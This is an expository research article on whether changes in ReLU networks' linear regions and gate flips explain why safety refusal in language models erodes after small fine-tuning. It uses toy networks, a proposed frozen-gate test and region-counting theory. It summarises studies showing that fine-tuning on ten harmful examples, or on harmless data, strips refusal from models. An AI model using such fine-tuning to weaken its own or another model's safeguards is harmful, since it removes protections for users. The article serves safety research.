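# Can piecewise-linear partition geometry explain why safety behaviour breaks under small weight changes?

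## ReLU networks, linear regions and refusal in language models

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose units leave positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Because this rule consists of two straight pieces, the network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into flat-sided regions, and within each region it only multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant. Researchers have studied this partition since at least 2014, mostly to measure how complicated a function a network can express.

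Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, contain blocks of the same general design. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a short round of further training, even on harmless text, can leave a model answering requests it used to refuse. One possible explanation, the *partition account*, is that a small change to the weights moves the boundaries between regions, so that a harmful request falls in a different region and the model handles it with a different matrix and constant.

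### Units, gates and regions

The input to a network is a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. A unit multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. The ReLU then replaces the total with zero if it is negative. So for any input the unit is either on or off, and that state is its *gate*. Training adjusts the weights and biases.

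*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which can be plotted on a plane. Its first two units compute, up to a scaling factor, x2 − x1 and x1 + x2. Unit 1 is on when the input lies above the rising diagonal, where x2 is larger than x1, and unit 2 is on when it lies above the falling diagonal. The two diagonals cut the plane into four wedges. Each wedge has its own *activation pattern*, the list of all gate states. Both units are on in the top wedge, both are off in the bottom one, and only one is on in each side wedge. A set of inputs that share an activation pattern is a *linear region*. The diagonals are *partition boundaries*, where some unit's total is exactly zero and its gate switches.

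Now give this network an output that adds the two units together and subtracts 2. The formula for the output depends on the wedge:

| Wedge | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | on | on | 2·x2 − 2 |
| Left | on | off | x2 − x1 − 2 |
| Right | off | on | x1 + x2 − 2 |
| Bottom | off | off | −2 |

Once the gates are fixed, the network computes an *affine map*, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, written Ax + b. This is because each unit that is on passes its total through unchanged, and each unit that is off contributes nothing. The output of a ReLU network is continuous across partition boundaries, and only its slope changes there. For example, on the wall between the top and right wedges, x1 equals x2 and both formulas give 2·x2 − 2.

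Each added unit adds a boundary, but the number of regions is limited by how the boundaries can cross. Eight units have 256 conceivable activation patterns, but eight lines can cut a plane into at most 37 pieces, as a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street illustrates. A unit in the second layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs, so its boundary is straight within each first-layer region and bends where it crosses into the next. When Sudjianto and colleagues add a second layer of four units to their example, the top wedge splits into 11 pieces and the whole sheet into 22. The bottom wedge stays in one piece because both first-layer units are off there, so the second layer receives the same values for every input in that wedge.

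Papers define "region" in different ways. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish activation regions, which have one activation pattern each and are always convex, from linear regions, which are connected areas where the network's slope is constant. Two neighbouring activation patterns can happen to produce the same map, in which case a single linear region contains both. For most weights the two counts are close. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use and gave an example of a six-unit network that has between three and seven regions, depending on the definition. For questions about gates, the natural definition is one activation pattern per region.

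### The general formula

The same description holds for a network of any size. If ω is a region, then for every input x in ω

f(x) = A_ω x + b_ω

where the matrix A_ω and the constant b_ω belong to that region. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, derived this from the theory of splines, which are functions pieced together from simple parts. Their starting point is that the ReLU is a maximum of two affine functions, zero and the input itself. Each layer is then a "max-affine spline", and a stack of such layers is again piecewise affine. The result covers convolutional and residual networks as well as plain ones.

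Fitting an ordinary spline means choosing both the pieces and the points where they meet. In a max-affine spline, the pieces determine those points, because a break falls wherever one piece overtakes another as the largest. The same weights therefore determine a network's linear regions and the affine map on each region. Fine-tuning has no separate set of weights for the regions that it could change while leaving the maps alone, or the reverse.

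Each first-layer unit has a hyperplane, a flat sheet with one dimension fewer than the input space. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes how the unit's weights set the tilt of the sheet, and how its bias, relative to the length of the weight vector, sets the sheet's distance from the origin. Deeper units have folded sheets, with a crease wherever they cross a sheet from an earlier layer.

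To write A_ω out, number the weight matrices W_0 to W_L from the input to the output. For each hidden layer k, let D_k be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on in region ω and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by D_k then does exactly what the ReLU does to inputs from that region, and the whole network collapses into a product:

A_ω = W_L D_L W_{L−1} D_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 D_1 W_0

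The constant b_ω is the sum of all the layers' biases, each multiplied by the W and D matrices that come after it. In the example on the sheet of paper, W_0 has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and W_1 is (1, 1). In the right wedge, D_1 has 0 and 1 on its diagonal, so the product W_1 D_1 W_0 is (1, 1), which gives the x1 + x2 in the table. When both gates are on, the product is (0, 2), which gives 2·x2.

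*Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) combines this formula with a distinction from earlier work between the "structural" knowledge in the gates and the "quantitative" knowledge in the weights. Training changes the W matrices directly, but it can change a D matrix only by pushing some unit's total through zero.

### Partition boundaries and decision boundaries

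Suppose the example network is a crude safety filter that refuses whenever its output is positive and answers otherwise. Its *decision boundary*, the surface on which behaviour changes, is where the output is zero. This is the line x2 = 1 in the top wedge, x1 + x2 = 2 in the right wedge and x2 − x1 = 2 in the left wedge. In the bottom wedge the output is always −2, so the filter never refuses there. The boundary is level from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) and slopes down on either side. It meets the X only at those two points, and it bends at both.

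So the refusal boundary differs from the partition boundaries. The inputs (0, 0.5) and (0, 3) lie in the same wedge, with the same gates and the same map, but the filter answers the first, with an output of −1, and refuses the second, with an output of 4. The inputs (3, 3.1) and (3.1, 3) lie on opposite sides of a partition boundary, and the filter refuses both, with outputs of 4.2 and 4.1.

Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs whose output equals a chosen threshold. Their formal definition of the partition excludes this boundary because the last layer has no ReLU and so adds no kink.

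The two boundaries can coincide in special cases. If the output subtracted 0 instead of 2, it would be zero throughout the bottom wedge and positive everywhere else, so the edge of refusal would run exactly along the two lower arms of the X. This requires the network to equal the threshold throughout some part of the partition. A lemma in *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (2022) shows that every such exceptional threshold is the network's constant value on some part. A partition has finitely many parts, so there are finitely many exceptional thresholds, and almost any small change to the threshold stops the two boundaries from coinciding.

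Larger networks have much more complicated partitions. Balestriero and colleagues show a slice through the input space of a five-layer network that distinguishes Egyptian cats from tabbies in photographs. The slice comes from *SplineCam* (2023), a method that computes both kinds of boundary exactly. Even this small window contains an enormous number of regions, and the decision boundary is a single hyperplane from the final layer, folded repeatedly by the layers before it. The decision boundary bends at partition boundaries, but knowing where those are isn't enough to locate it.

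### Refusal and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each token has a vector, the *residual stream*, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to that vector in two steps. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and then the *MLP block* (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each vector separately through a wide layer of units. These are the units with gates. A transformer only loosely matches a ReLU network, because attention is not piecewise linear and most current models use smooth variants of the ReLU.

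A model that has only learned to predict text will readily continue a harmful request. Developers therefore add safety training, usually by showing the model examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and by rewarding answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The partition account concerns *refusal*, in which the model declines a harmful request. *Harmful compliance* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

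Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, for example by a company that wants a customer-service assistant. It can adjust every weight, but many users choose a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W_0 unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so the layer uses W_0 + BA. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 8 as a typical rank, or inner dimension of the product, for a matrix 4,096 numbers wide. If the matrix is square, LoRA then trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The change is "small" only in the sense that a low rank restricts the directions in which the matrix can move, because the rank doesn't limit how far it moves.

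Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the fragility of refusal widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. In a deliberate attack, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then followed nearly any harmful instruction. More puzzlingly, fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusal. They fine-tuned two models for one pass over Alpaca, a common dataset of everyday instructions and answers, then posed 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, did somewhat less damage. For Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, which fits the idea that larger weight changes do more harm. They suggest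 that the cause may be forgetting or a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but they did not test either explanation.

The effect persists in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found weakened refusal in 84 of 138 models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 LoRA steps on Alpaca, it starts planning the robbery. After 200 steps of the same recipe on mathematical word problems instead, it still refuses. The weights changed only a little in both cases, so a small weight change alone can't explain why one model stopped refusing and the other didn't.

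### The partition account as three claims

A *gate flip* is a gate that changes state for a fixed input because the weights changed. In those terms the partition account makes three claims:

1. Refusal depends on which linear region an input falls in.
2. Fine-tuning moves partition boundaries across harmful requests, so that gates flip for those requests.
3. These gate flips, and not changes to the maps inside regions, cause the lost refusals.

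The toy filter shows that these claims do not follow from one another. Knowing the region is enough to predict the filter's behaviour in the bottom wedge, where it never refuses, but not in the top wedge, where it refuses some inputs and not others. If the output subtracts 5 instead of 2, the score for (0, 2) falls from 2 to −1, so the filter no longer refuses that input, although no wall has moved and no gate has flipped. If the output still subtracts 2 but the bias of unit 1 drops by 0.2, the wall moves across (3, 3.1) and unit 1 switches off for that input, but the output only falls from 4.2 to 4.1 and the filter still refuses. Evidence that gates flip during fine-tuning would therefore support the second claim but leave the third unresolved.

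*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) gives some reason to look at the gates. It reports experiments that transplanted weights in two families of models, and the refusal behaviour that could be transferred was mainly in the MLP blocks, which contain the gates, especially in layers 8 to 11. But these blocks also contain a large share of the ordinary weights, so the result doesn't favour flipped gates over altered maps. The LoRA runs of Cao and colleagues are a further complication because they trained only attention matrices, which left the weights that set each MLP block's own walls unchanged. If gates flipped in those models, it was because the vectors arriving at the block had moved across the walls. Traced back to the input of the whole network, that still counts as a boundary moving over a request, though not in the sense the phrase usually suggests.

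The *frozen-gate test* can check the third claim directly. It runs the changed weights with the gate states that the original model had for the same input. *Flat oceans* (2026) applies the same idea to small networks that classify handwritten digits, and splits their response to a weight change into a "frozen" part and a part due to activation transitions. For refusal, the most informative cases are harmful requests that a model answers only after fine-tuning. If restoring the original gate states makes the model refuse them again, the gate flips were necessary for the loss of refusal. If the model still answers, the changes to the maps were enough by themselves.

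## What a small weight change does to regions and to the maps inside them

The same weights determine a ReLU network's regions and the maps inside them, so changing a single weight usually affects both. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) give an example with one input and three hidden units. Between −1 and 2, their network has three regions, with boundaries at 0 and 1. When they double the weight leading into the third unit, the slope in the last region changes and the boundary at 1 moves to 0.5. They call this *coupling*. Finding out whether a lost refusal came from a moved boundary or an altered map therefore requires separating the two effects.

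### Splitting the change in one hidden layer

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, write a ReLU unit as the product of a gate and a linear function. Let z_i be the total of unit i for some input, and let g_i be 1 if that total is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit's output is then g_i z_i, and a network with one hidden layer and a single output computes

f = c + Σ v_i g_i z_i

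where v_i is the unit's output weight and c is a constant. After fine-tuning, the same input produces new values f′, c′, v_i′, g_i′ and z_i′. Now run the new weights with the old gates:

f_frozen = c′ + Σ v_i′ g_i z_i′

This gives an exact split of the change in the output:

f′ − f = (f_frozen − f) + (f′ − f_frozen)

The first bracket is the *in-region part*, the change that would have happened if no gate had changed state. The second is the *flip part*. Units that kept their gate state cancel out, and each flipped unit contributes (g_i′ − g_i) v_i′ z_i′.

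A flipped unit's total has changed sign, so it passed through zero on the way from z_i to z_i′ and can't have ended up further from zero than the distance it moved, |Δz_i|. The flip therefore contributes at most |v_i′||Δz_i|, where v_i′ is the output weight. If the output weight is 3 and the total moves by 0.01, the flip changes the output by at most 0.03.

The output doesn't jump when a weight change moves a partition boundary past an input, because the flipped unit's contribution starts at zero and grows gradually. Behaviour can still change abruptly, since a refusal score that moves from 0.01 to −0.01 turns a refusal into an answer. That abruptness comes from the decision threshold, and it would be the same if the score crossed zero inside a single region.

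The sign of the flip part is also predictable. When a unit switches on, it adds v_i′z_i′, with z_i′ positive, which the frozen-gate network leaves out. When a unit switches off, it contributes zero, but the frozen-gate network still includes v_i′z_i′, with z_i′ negative. In both cases, the flip adds v_i′|z_i′| relative to the frozen-gate network, so flips can lower a refusal score relative to that network only through units with negative output weights, whose activity counts against refusing.

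### A refusal score with three units

Take a network with two inputs and three hidden units, whose totals are

- z1 = x1 − x2 − 0.1
- z2 = x1 + x2 − 0.5
- z3 = x2 − 0.45

The refusal score is 4·ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 6·ReLU(z3) − 0.7, and the model refuses when the score is positive. The input (0.6, 0.4) stands for a harmful request. For this input, z1, z2 and z3 are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.05, so units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off. The score is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the model refuses.

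Here are four small changes, each of which makes the model answer instead:

| Change | New score | Score with the original gates | Gate flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Bias of unit 1 from −0.1 to −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.08 | none |
| (b) Output weight of unit 1 from 4 to 1.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 | none |
| (c) Bias of unit 3 from −0.45 to −0.35 | −0.1 | 0.2 | unit 3 switches on |
| (d) Bias of unit 1 from −0.1 to −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | unit 1 switches off |

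Change (b) moves no boundary at all. It only reduces how much unit 1 counts towards refusal.

In (a), a boundary moves from the line x1 − x2 = 0.1 to the line x1 − x2 = 0.17. The request has x1 − x2 = 0.2, so the boundary gets closer but doesn't reach it. The model stops refusing because unit 1's output drops from 0.1 to 0.03 within the same region. Someone tracking the boundaries could easily mistake the boundary's approach for the cause.

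Only (c) fits the partition account. Unit 3's boundary moves from x2 = 0.45 to x2 = 0.35, passing the request. The unit switches on with a total of 0.05, which lowers the score by 0.3. With the original gates, the score would have stayed at 0.2 and the model would still refuse. The change is gradual here too. The score stays the same until the bias has risen by 0.05, then falls by 0.06 for every further 0.01, reaching zero when the bias has risen by about 0.083.

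In (d), a gate flips and the refusal disappears, but the partition account is still wrong. Lowering unit 1's bias reduces its support for refusal until the unit switches off. With the original gates, the negative total would have lowered the score further, to −0.6, so the flip limited the damage. A researcher who found flipped gates on exactly the requests that a model had stopped refusing could be looking at many cases like this one.

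### Why small changes should act mostly inside regions

Suppose fine-tuning moves each unit's total by roughly δ. The in-region part adds up these shifts over all the units that are on, so it grows in proportion to δ. The flip part is smaller because only units whose totals were within about δ of zero can flip. If totals are spread smoothly around zero, the share of such units is proportional to δ. Each flip also contributes at most about δ times an output weight, so the flip part grows in proportion to δ². Halving the weight change should therefore halve the in-region part and quarter the flip part.

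In a made-up example, 1,000 units have totals spread evenly between −1 and 1 and output weights of 1 or −1, and each total moves up or down by 0.01 at random. About five gates flip, each contributing 0.005 on average, so the flip part is around 0.025 even if all five change the output in the same direction. The 500 or so units that were on produce an in-region part of about 0.22 if their contributions partly cancel, as random ones do, and 5 if they all change the output in the same direction.

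*Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (2023) contains a lemma that covers the first step of this argument for one hidden layer with random weights. A unit can flip only if its original total was closer to zero than the combined size of the changes to its weights and bias. The probability of this is at most proportional to that combined size, and it falls quickly as the threshold for switching on rises, because most units are then far below the threshold.

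Pérez-Corral and colleagues prove a stronger result for very small changes. For almost every choice of weights and almost every input, there is a radius ε such that any weight change smaller than ε flips no gates, so the input's activation pattern stays the same. For a typical input, no unit's total is exactly zero. Each total varies continuously with the weights, so it keeps its sign within some radius. The number of units is finite, so the smallest of these radii is greater than zero, and no gate flips within it. "Almost every" excludes inputs that lie exactly on a boundary and degenerate weights. For example, if all of a unit's weights are zero, its total is zero for every input, and a tiny weight change can flip its gate for a whole range of inputs.

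Within this radius the partition account is false, because any change in refusal must come through the maps. But the radius is a minimum over all units, so it can be tiny. If only the biases change in the three-unit example, unit 2 keeps its state for shifts up to 0.5, unit 1 for shifts up to 0.1, and unit 3 for shifts up to only 0.05, so the radius for the whole network is 0.05. GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP units each, which makes 98,304 gates for every token. If those units were ReLUs with totals spread evenly between −1 and 1, the nearest total would typically lie about 0.00001 from zero. For a prompt of 100 tokens, it would be about a hundred times closer. In a deep network, changing one early weight can also move totals in every later layer, which shrinks the radius further. Any useful amount of fine-tuning would probably exceed the radius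 almost immediately.

That doesn't make refusal fragile, though. The first gate to flip does so when its total is very close to zero, so by the bound above it contributes almost nothing. The guarantee ends at the radius, but behaviour may not change until well beyond it. We need to measure how far inputs typically lie from a boundary and how many gates flip during training.

### Where the heuristic fails

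The δ² rule describes a sum over many units and can fail for a particular request. In (c), a single unit near its boundary has an output weight of −6 and determines the outcome alone.

The heuristic can also fail when flips are coordinated. Gradient descent doesn't move totals at random, so it can push many units in the same direction. If many of those units have totals just below zero and negative output weights, they can all switch on together and their effects add up, while the in-region shifts may largely cancel. In the example with 1,000 units, moving each total by 0.1 instead of 0.01 flips about 50 gates. If all of those flips push the output the same way, they contribute about 2.5, slightly more than the roughly 2.2 that random in-region shifts would produce. The heuristic also assumes that totals don't cluster near zero.

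Depth makes matters worse, because a flip in one layer changes the totals in the next, which can flip more gates there. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) bounds the number of flips for very wide ReLU networks close to their random starting weights. The paper measures a weight change by ω, the largest factor by which the change to any layer's matrix can stretch a vector. In a network with L layers of m units, the number of flips per layer is at most of order mLω^(2/3). For small ω, this bound is much larger than one proportional to ω, because it covers the worst possible change of a given size, which is concentrated on the units closest to their boundaries.

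They also bound the error of a *first-order prediction*, which extrapolates linearly from the output's response to infinitesimal weight changes. This error includes the effects of flips and of interactions between changes in different layers. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of order L³ω^(4/3)√m. The exponent of ω is therefore 4/3, compared with 2 in the simple argument. For ω = 0.001, ω² is one in a million and ω^(4/3) is one in ten thousand. Because the exponent is still above 1, the error becomes small relative to the first-order change as ω shrinks. But L³ is 13,824 for a 24-layer network, so at realistic depths the bound does not rule out a substantial effect from flips.

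These are upper limits, so they don't show that flips matter. Much of the proof goes into showing that the errors don't grow exponentially with depth, as a naive layer-by-layer argument would allow. The theorem also concerns networks near random weights, while fine-tuning starts from trained weights. I would treat the δ² rule as a reasonable default for small changes to shallow networks, but whether it holds for a fine-tuned language model is an open question.

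### The same boundary in two input spaces

So far the units have taken the network's input directly. In a language model, an MLP block's input is the vector that earlier layers produce, so "the boundary moved" is ambiguous.

Suppose the three-unit network is a block inside a larger model, and its input for the harmful request is (0.6, 0.4). Fine-tuning does not change the block, but it does change an earlier layer. That layer used to pass its two numbers through unchanged, and now it adds 0.06 to the second. The block therefore receives (0.6, 0.46), and its totals become 0.04, 0.56 and 0.01. Unit 3 switches on, and the score falls to −0.04.

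In the block's own input space, unit 3's boundary is still the line x2 = 0.45, and the request's vector has moved across it. The same change can be described in the earlier layer's input space, where the request is still at 0.4 and the boundary has moved from 0.45 to 0.39. Changing earlier weights moves the partition of the network's input space, but it can't move the partition of the block's input space, which depends only on the block's weights.

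*What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that fixing a unit's weights in a transformer doesn't shield the unit from training elsewhere, because changes still reach it through the residual stream, even if the attention weights are fixed too. A unit's gate can therefore flip while its weights are frozen. This could have happened in the attention-only LoRA runs of Cao and colleagues, but their measurements can't settle whether it did. They measured how far a request's vector moved, relative to the distance between the model's average vectors for harmful and harmless requests, and a vector can move far without crossing a boundary or cross several over a short distance.

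In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a real example in which activation vectors moved while the region boundaries stayed nearly still. They trained GPT-2 medium to write less toxic text with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, including those of the MLP units that promote toxic words. All of them kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means an identical direction. But the input to those MLP units did change, because many small adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the regions where the units become active.

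This gives limited support to the partition account, in which safety training moves vectors out of some regions and fine-tuning perhaps moves them back, because the most toxic units explain only part of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models, including GPT-2 medium, and gave the 256 most toxic units their average post-DPO activations, leaving everything else as it was before DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Most of the rest came from small shifts across all MLP units, of which slightly more than half pushed away from toxicity and the others pushed towards it.

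Widespread small shifts look more like change within a region than like a few decisive flips. But Yang and colleagues replaced whole activation values, so their method can't distinguish a unit that switched off from one that only weakened. They also studied toxicity, which is a different behaviour from refusal.

### Networks with separate gates and values

Sotoudeh and Thakur remove the coupling by giving a network two sets of weights. In a *decoupled network*, the activation channel is an ordinary network that determines which gates are on. The value channel receives the same input, uses the activation channel's gates, and produces the network's output. If both channels have the same weights, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. Editing only the value channel then changes the maps but leaves every gate and region unchanged.

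They built this to correct known mistakes in networks. With the gates fixed, the output depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the value channel, so linear programming, an efficient standard method, can find the smallest edit to that layer that meets a list of requirements, or prove that none exists. In their example, a three-unit network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. They require an output between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. Changing two weights meets both requirements without moving any boundary.

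Behaviour can therefore change a lot while the regions stay fixed. Other research seems to conflict with this, because it attributes most of what a network learns to the gates. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) breaks a network into paths, each running from one input number through one unit per layer to the output. A path is active when all the gates along it are on, and its value is the product of its weights. The output is the sum, over all active paths, of the path's input number times its value. This sum is the matrix product for A_ω, multiplied out.

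They then copied the gates from a trained network, froze them, and trained new weights from a random start. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best of these networks reached 79.7% accuracy, against 80.3% for an ordinary ReLU network of the same design. Accuracy was only 67.1% when the frozen gates came from an untrained network. They conclude that almost all the useful information is stored in the gates.

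I think the numbers support a weaker conclusion.

Guessing would score 10%, so random gates achieve about four-fifths of the accuracy above chance. The gap is smaller on handwritten digits, with about 96% for random gates and 98% for an ordinary network. Fiat and colleagues also found that networks with fixed random gates often perform similarly to ReLU networks. Retraining also used all the labelled training data again. The experiment therefore measures how useful the learned gates are as a starting point, but doesn't show that a particular behaviour of the original network depended more on its gates than on its weights.

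*GLAI* (Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) applies this separation to training. It trains a small ReLU network until its gates settle, freezes the gates, and then trains only the path values. The result matches or beats ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, and training was 1.92 times faster on average across six settings. So even if the gates hold much of what a network has learned, it can still learn a great deal more without changing them. This gives the partition account mixed support, since refusal may well depend on the gates, but fine-tuning may still break it without changing them.

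### Building the frozen-gate test

The frozen-gate test uses a decoupled network, with the original model as the activation channel and the fine-tuned model as the value channel. A researcher records the original model's gate for every MLP unit at every token, then compares the decoupled network's refusal score with the scores of the two ordinary models.

With several layers, the frozen-gate run uses the new weights and the old gates in every layer, so it computes W_L′ D_L ⋯ D_1 W_0′ x (plus the biases). Switching the layers to their new gates one at a time, from first to last, turns this output into the fine-tuned model's output. The change at each step is that layer's share of the flip part, and the shares add up to it exactly. *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (2018) uses a similar comparison in a proof, between a network and a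 "pseudo network" that differs only in its gates. It bounds the effect of gate changes in the first layer and then in the second.

The direction of the swap matters. Putting the fine-tuned model's gates into the original weights to see whether refusal disappears can make a harmful flip appear to strengthen refusal. In (c), this swap switches unit 3 on while its total is still −0.05, so the unit adds 0.3 to the score, which rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The flip does harm only in combination with the new bias, so the frozen-gate test can't show that a flip would have been enough without the new weights.

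A yes-or-no result can also mislead. When the block received (0.6, 0.46), its score fell by 0.24, from 0.2 to −0.04. With the original gates, the score would have been 0.02 and the model would still have refused, so the test would count this case as support for the partition account. Yet the in-region change accounted for 0.18 of the drop and the flip for only 0.06. The flip changed the outcome because the in-region change had already removed nearly all of the margin. A useful report would give both amounts for each request.

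Language models raise further problems. The two models soon write different text, and their gates are comparable only while they read the same tokens, so the start of the answer is the natural place to measure. The experimenter also has to decide whether attention should be recomputed or keep its original pattern. Imposing old gates can push a model into internal states that never occur in normal use, and a damaged model might fail to answer for reasons unrelated to refusal. Sensible controls would be running the same swap on harmless requests and resetting an equal number of randomly chosen gates. For smooth units, which have no on-off gate to record, Sotoudeh and Thakur's construction replaces each unit's curve with its tangent at the original total. Their exact results about regions then no longer apply, but the separation of channels still does.

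No one appears to have published a frozen-gate test of refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, then copied the residual-stream vector at the start of the answer from one version of the model into the other, one layer at a time. They measured refusal as the model's highest score for a refusal word minus its highest score for a compliance word. Copying the vector at the last layer had the largest effect, and they conclude that late layers control the switch between refusing and complying.

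Such a swap carries over everything the earlier layers computed, whether a flipped gate or an altered map produced it. A swap after the last layer is also bound to have a large effect, because only a normalisation step and the conversion into word scores remain. But a frozen-gate test could use the same pairs of models and the same refusal score. The extra work would be to record the original model's gates and impose them on the fine-tuned one.

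## Counting linear regions and what the counts can show

The number of gates that a small weight change flips depends on how densely partition boundaries fill the space around an input. Researchers began counting regions for a different reason. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) used the number of linear regions to compare what deep and shallow networks of the same size can compute.

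### The largest possible count

A straight line on a sheet of paper can cross each earlier line only once. The fourth line therefore meets at most three others, which cut it into four pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. In general the nth line adds at most n regions, so n lines make at most

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions. That is 7 for three lines and 5,051 for a hundred. The terms count the blank sheet, the lines, and the points where two lines cross.

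A layer of n ReLU units with d inputs has n hyperplanes in d dimensions. The same bookkeeping then continues with the places where three hyperplanes meet, then four, and so on up to d. The maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ⋯ + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j units out of n. A layer reaches this maximum when its hyperplanes are in general position, which excludes coincidences such as parallel hyperplanes. Random weights almost always meet that condition. With at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2^n, so every conceivable activation pattern occurs somewhere. With far more units than inputs, it is close to n^d/d!. An MLP block in GPT-2 medium receives 1,024 numbers per token. If its 4,096 units were ReLUs, its maximum would be a number with about a thousand digits.

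Depth raises the maximum further, because early layers can fold the input space, mapping different inputs to the same value. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1. Its first layer computes ReLU(2x) and ReLU(4x − 2), and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The difference rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6, so a later boundary at 0.6 appears at both 0.3 and 0.7 in the original input. Each further layer of this kind doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two units make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units makes at most 21.

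Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, turned folding into a general formula. Take n_0 inputs and L hidden layers with n_1 to n_L units, where no layer has fewer units than there are inputs. In every layer but the last, they divide the units into one group per input, and each group folds its own coordinate. The last layer then slices up the folded space. Some choice of weights therefore gives at least

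⌊n_1/n_0⌋^(n_0) × ⋯ × ⌊n_(L−1)/n_0⌋^(n_0) × [C(n_L, 0) + ⋯ + C(n_L, n_0)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For two inputs and three layers of eight units, this is 4² × 4² × 37, or 9,472. A single layer with the same 24 units makes at most 301.

### How many regions ordinary networks have

Folding needs carefully chosen weights, and a network whose weights are all zero has only one region, however large it is. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, asked where ordinary networks fall between these extremes. They began with a sawtooth network that uses 3n + 4 units to produce 2^n teeth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases sharply reduced the number of linear pieces.

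This is compatible with Montúfar and colleagues' observation that a small enough weight change never reduces the number of regions, because every region has some volume, which a tiny change can't remove. How small the change must be depends on the smallest regions, which are minute in a network with exponentially many teeth. The total can also stay the same while every boundary moves.

Hanin and Rolnick's main result is that in networks with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment through the input space grows in proportion to the segment's length times the number of units. A new region can start only where some unit's total crosses zero. To cross many times, a unit's total would have to rise and fall through zero repeatedly. With random weights, the total usually changes at a moderate rate and the bias is random too, so the unit crosses only a few times,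 whichever layer it is in. Adding up the crossings across units gives linear growth, whereas folding would give exponential growth.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick extended this from lines to volumes. For a network with N units and d inputs, where N is at least d, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

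The constant T depends on how steeply the units' totals change and how tightly their biases cluster. The formula does not include depth and has the same form as the count for one wide layer. For the network with three layers of eight units, the paper's rule of thumb predicts about 24²/2 = 288 regions, whereas folding can produce 9,472.

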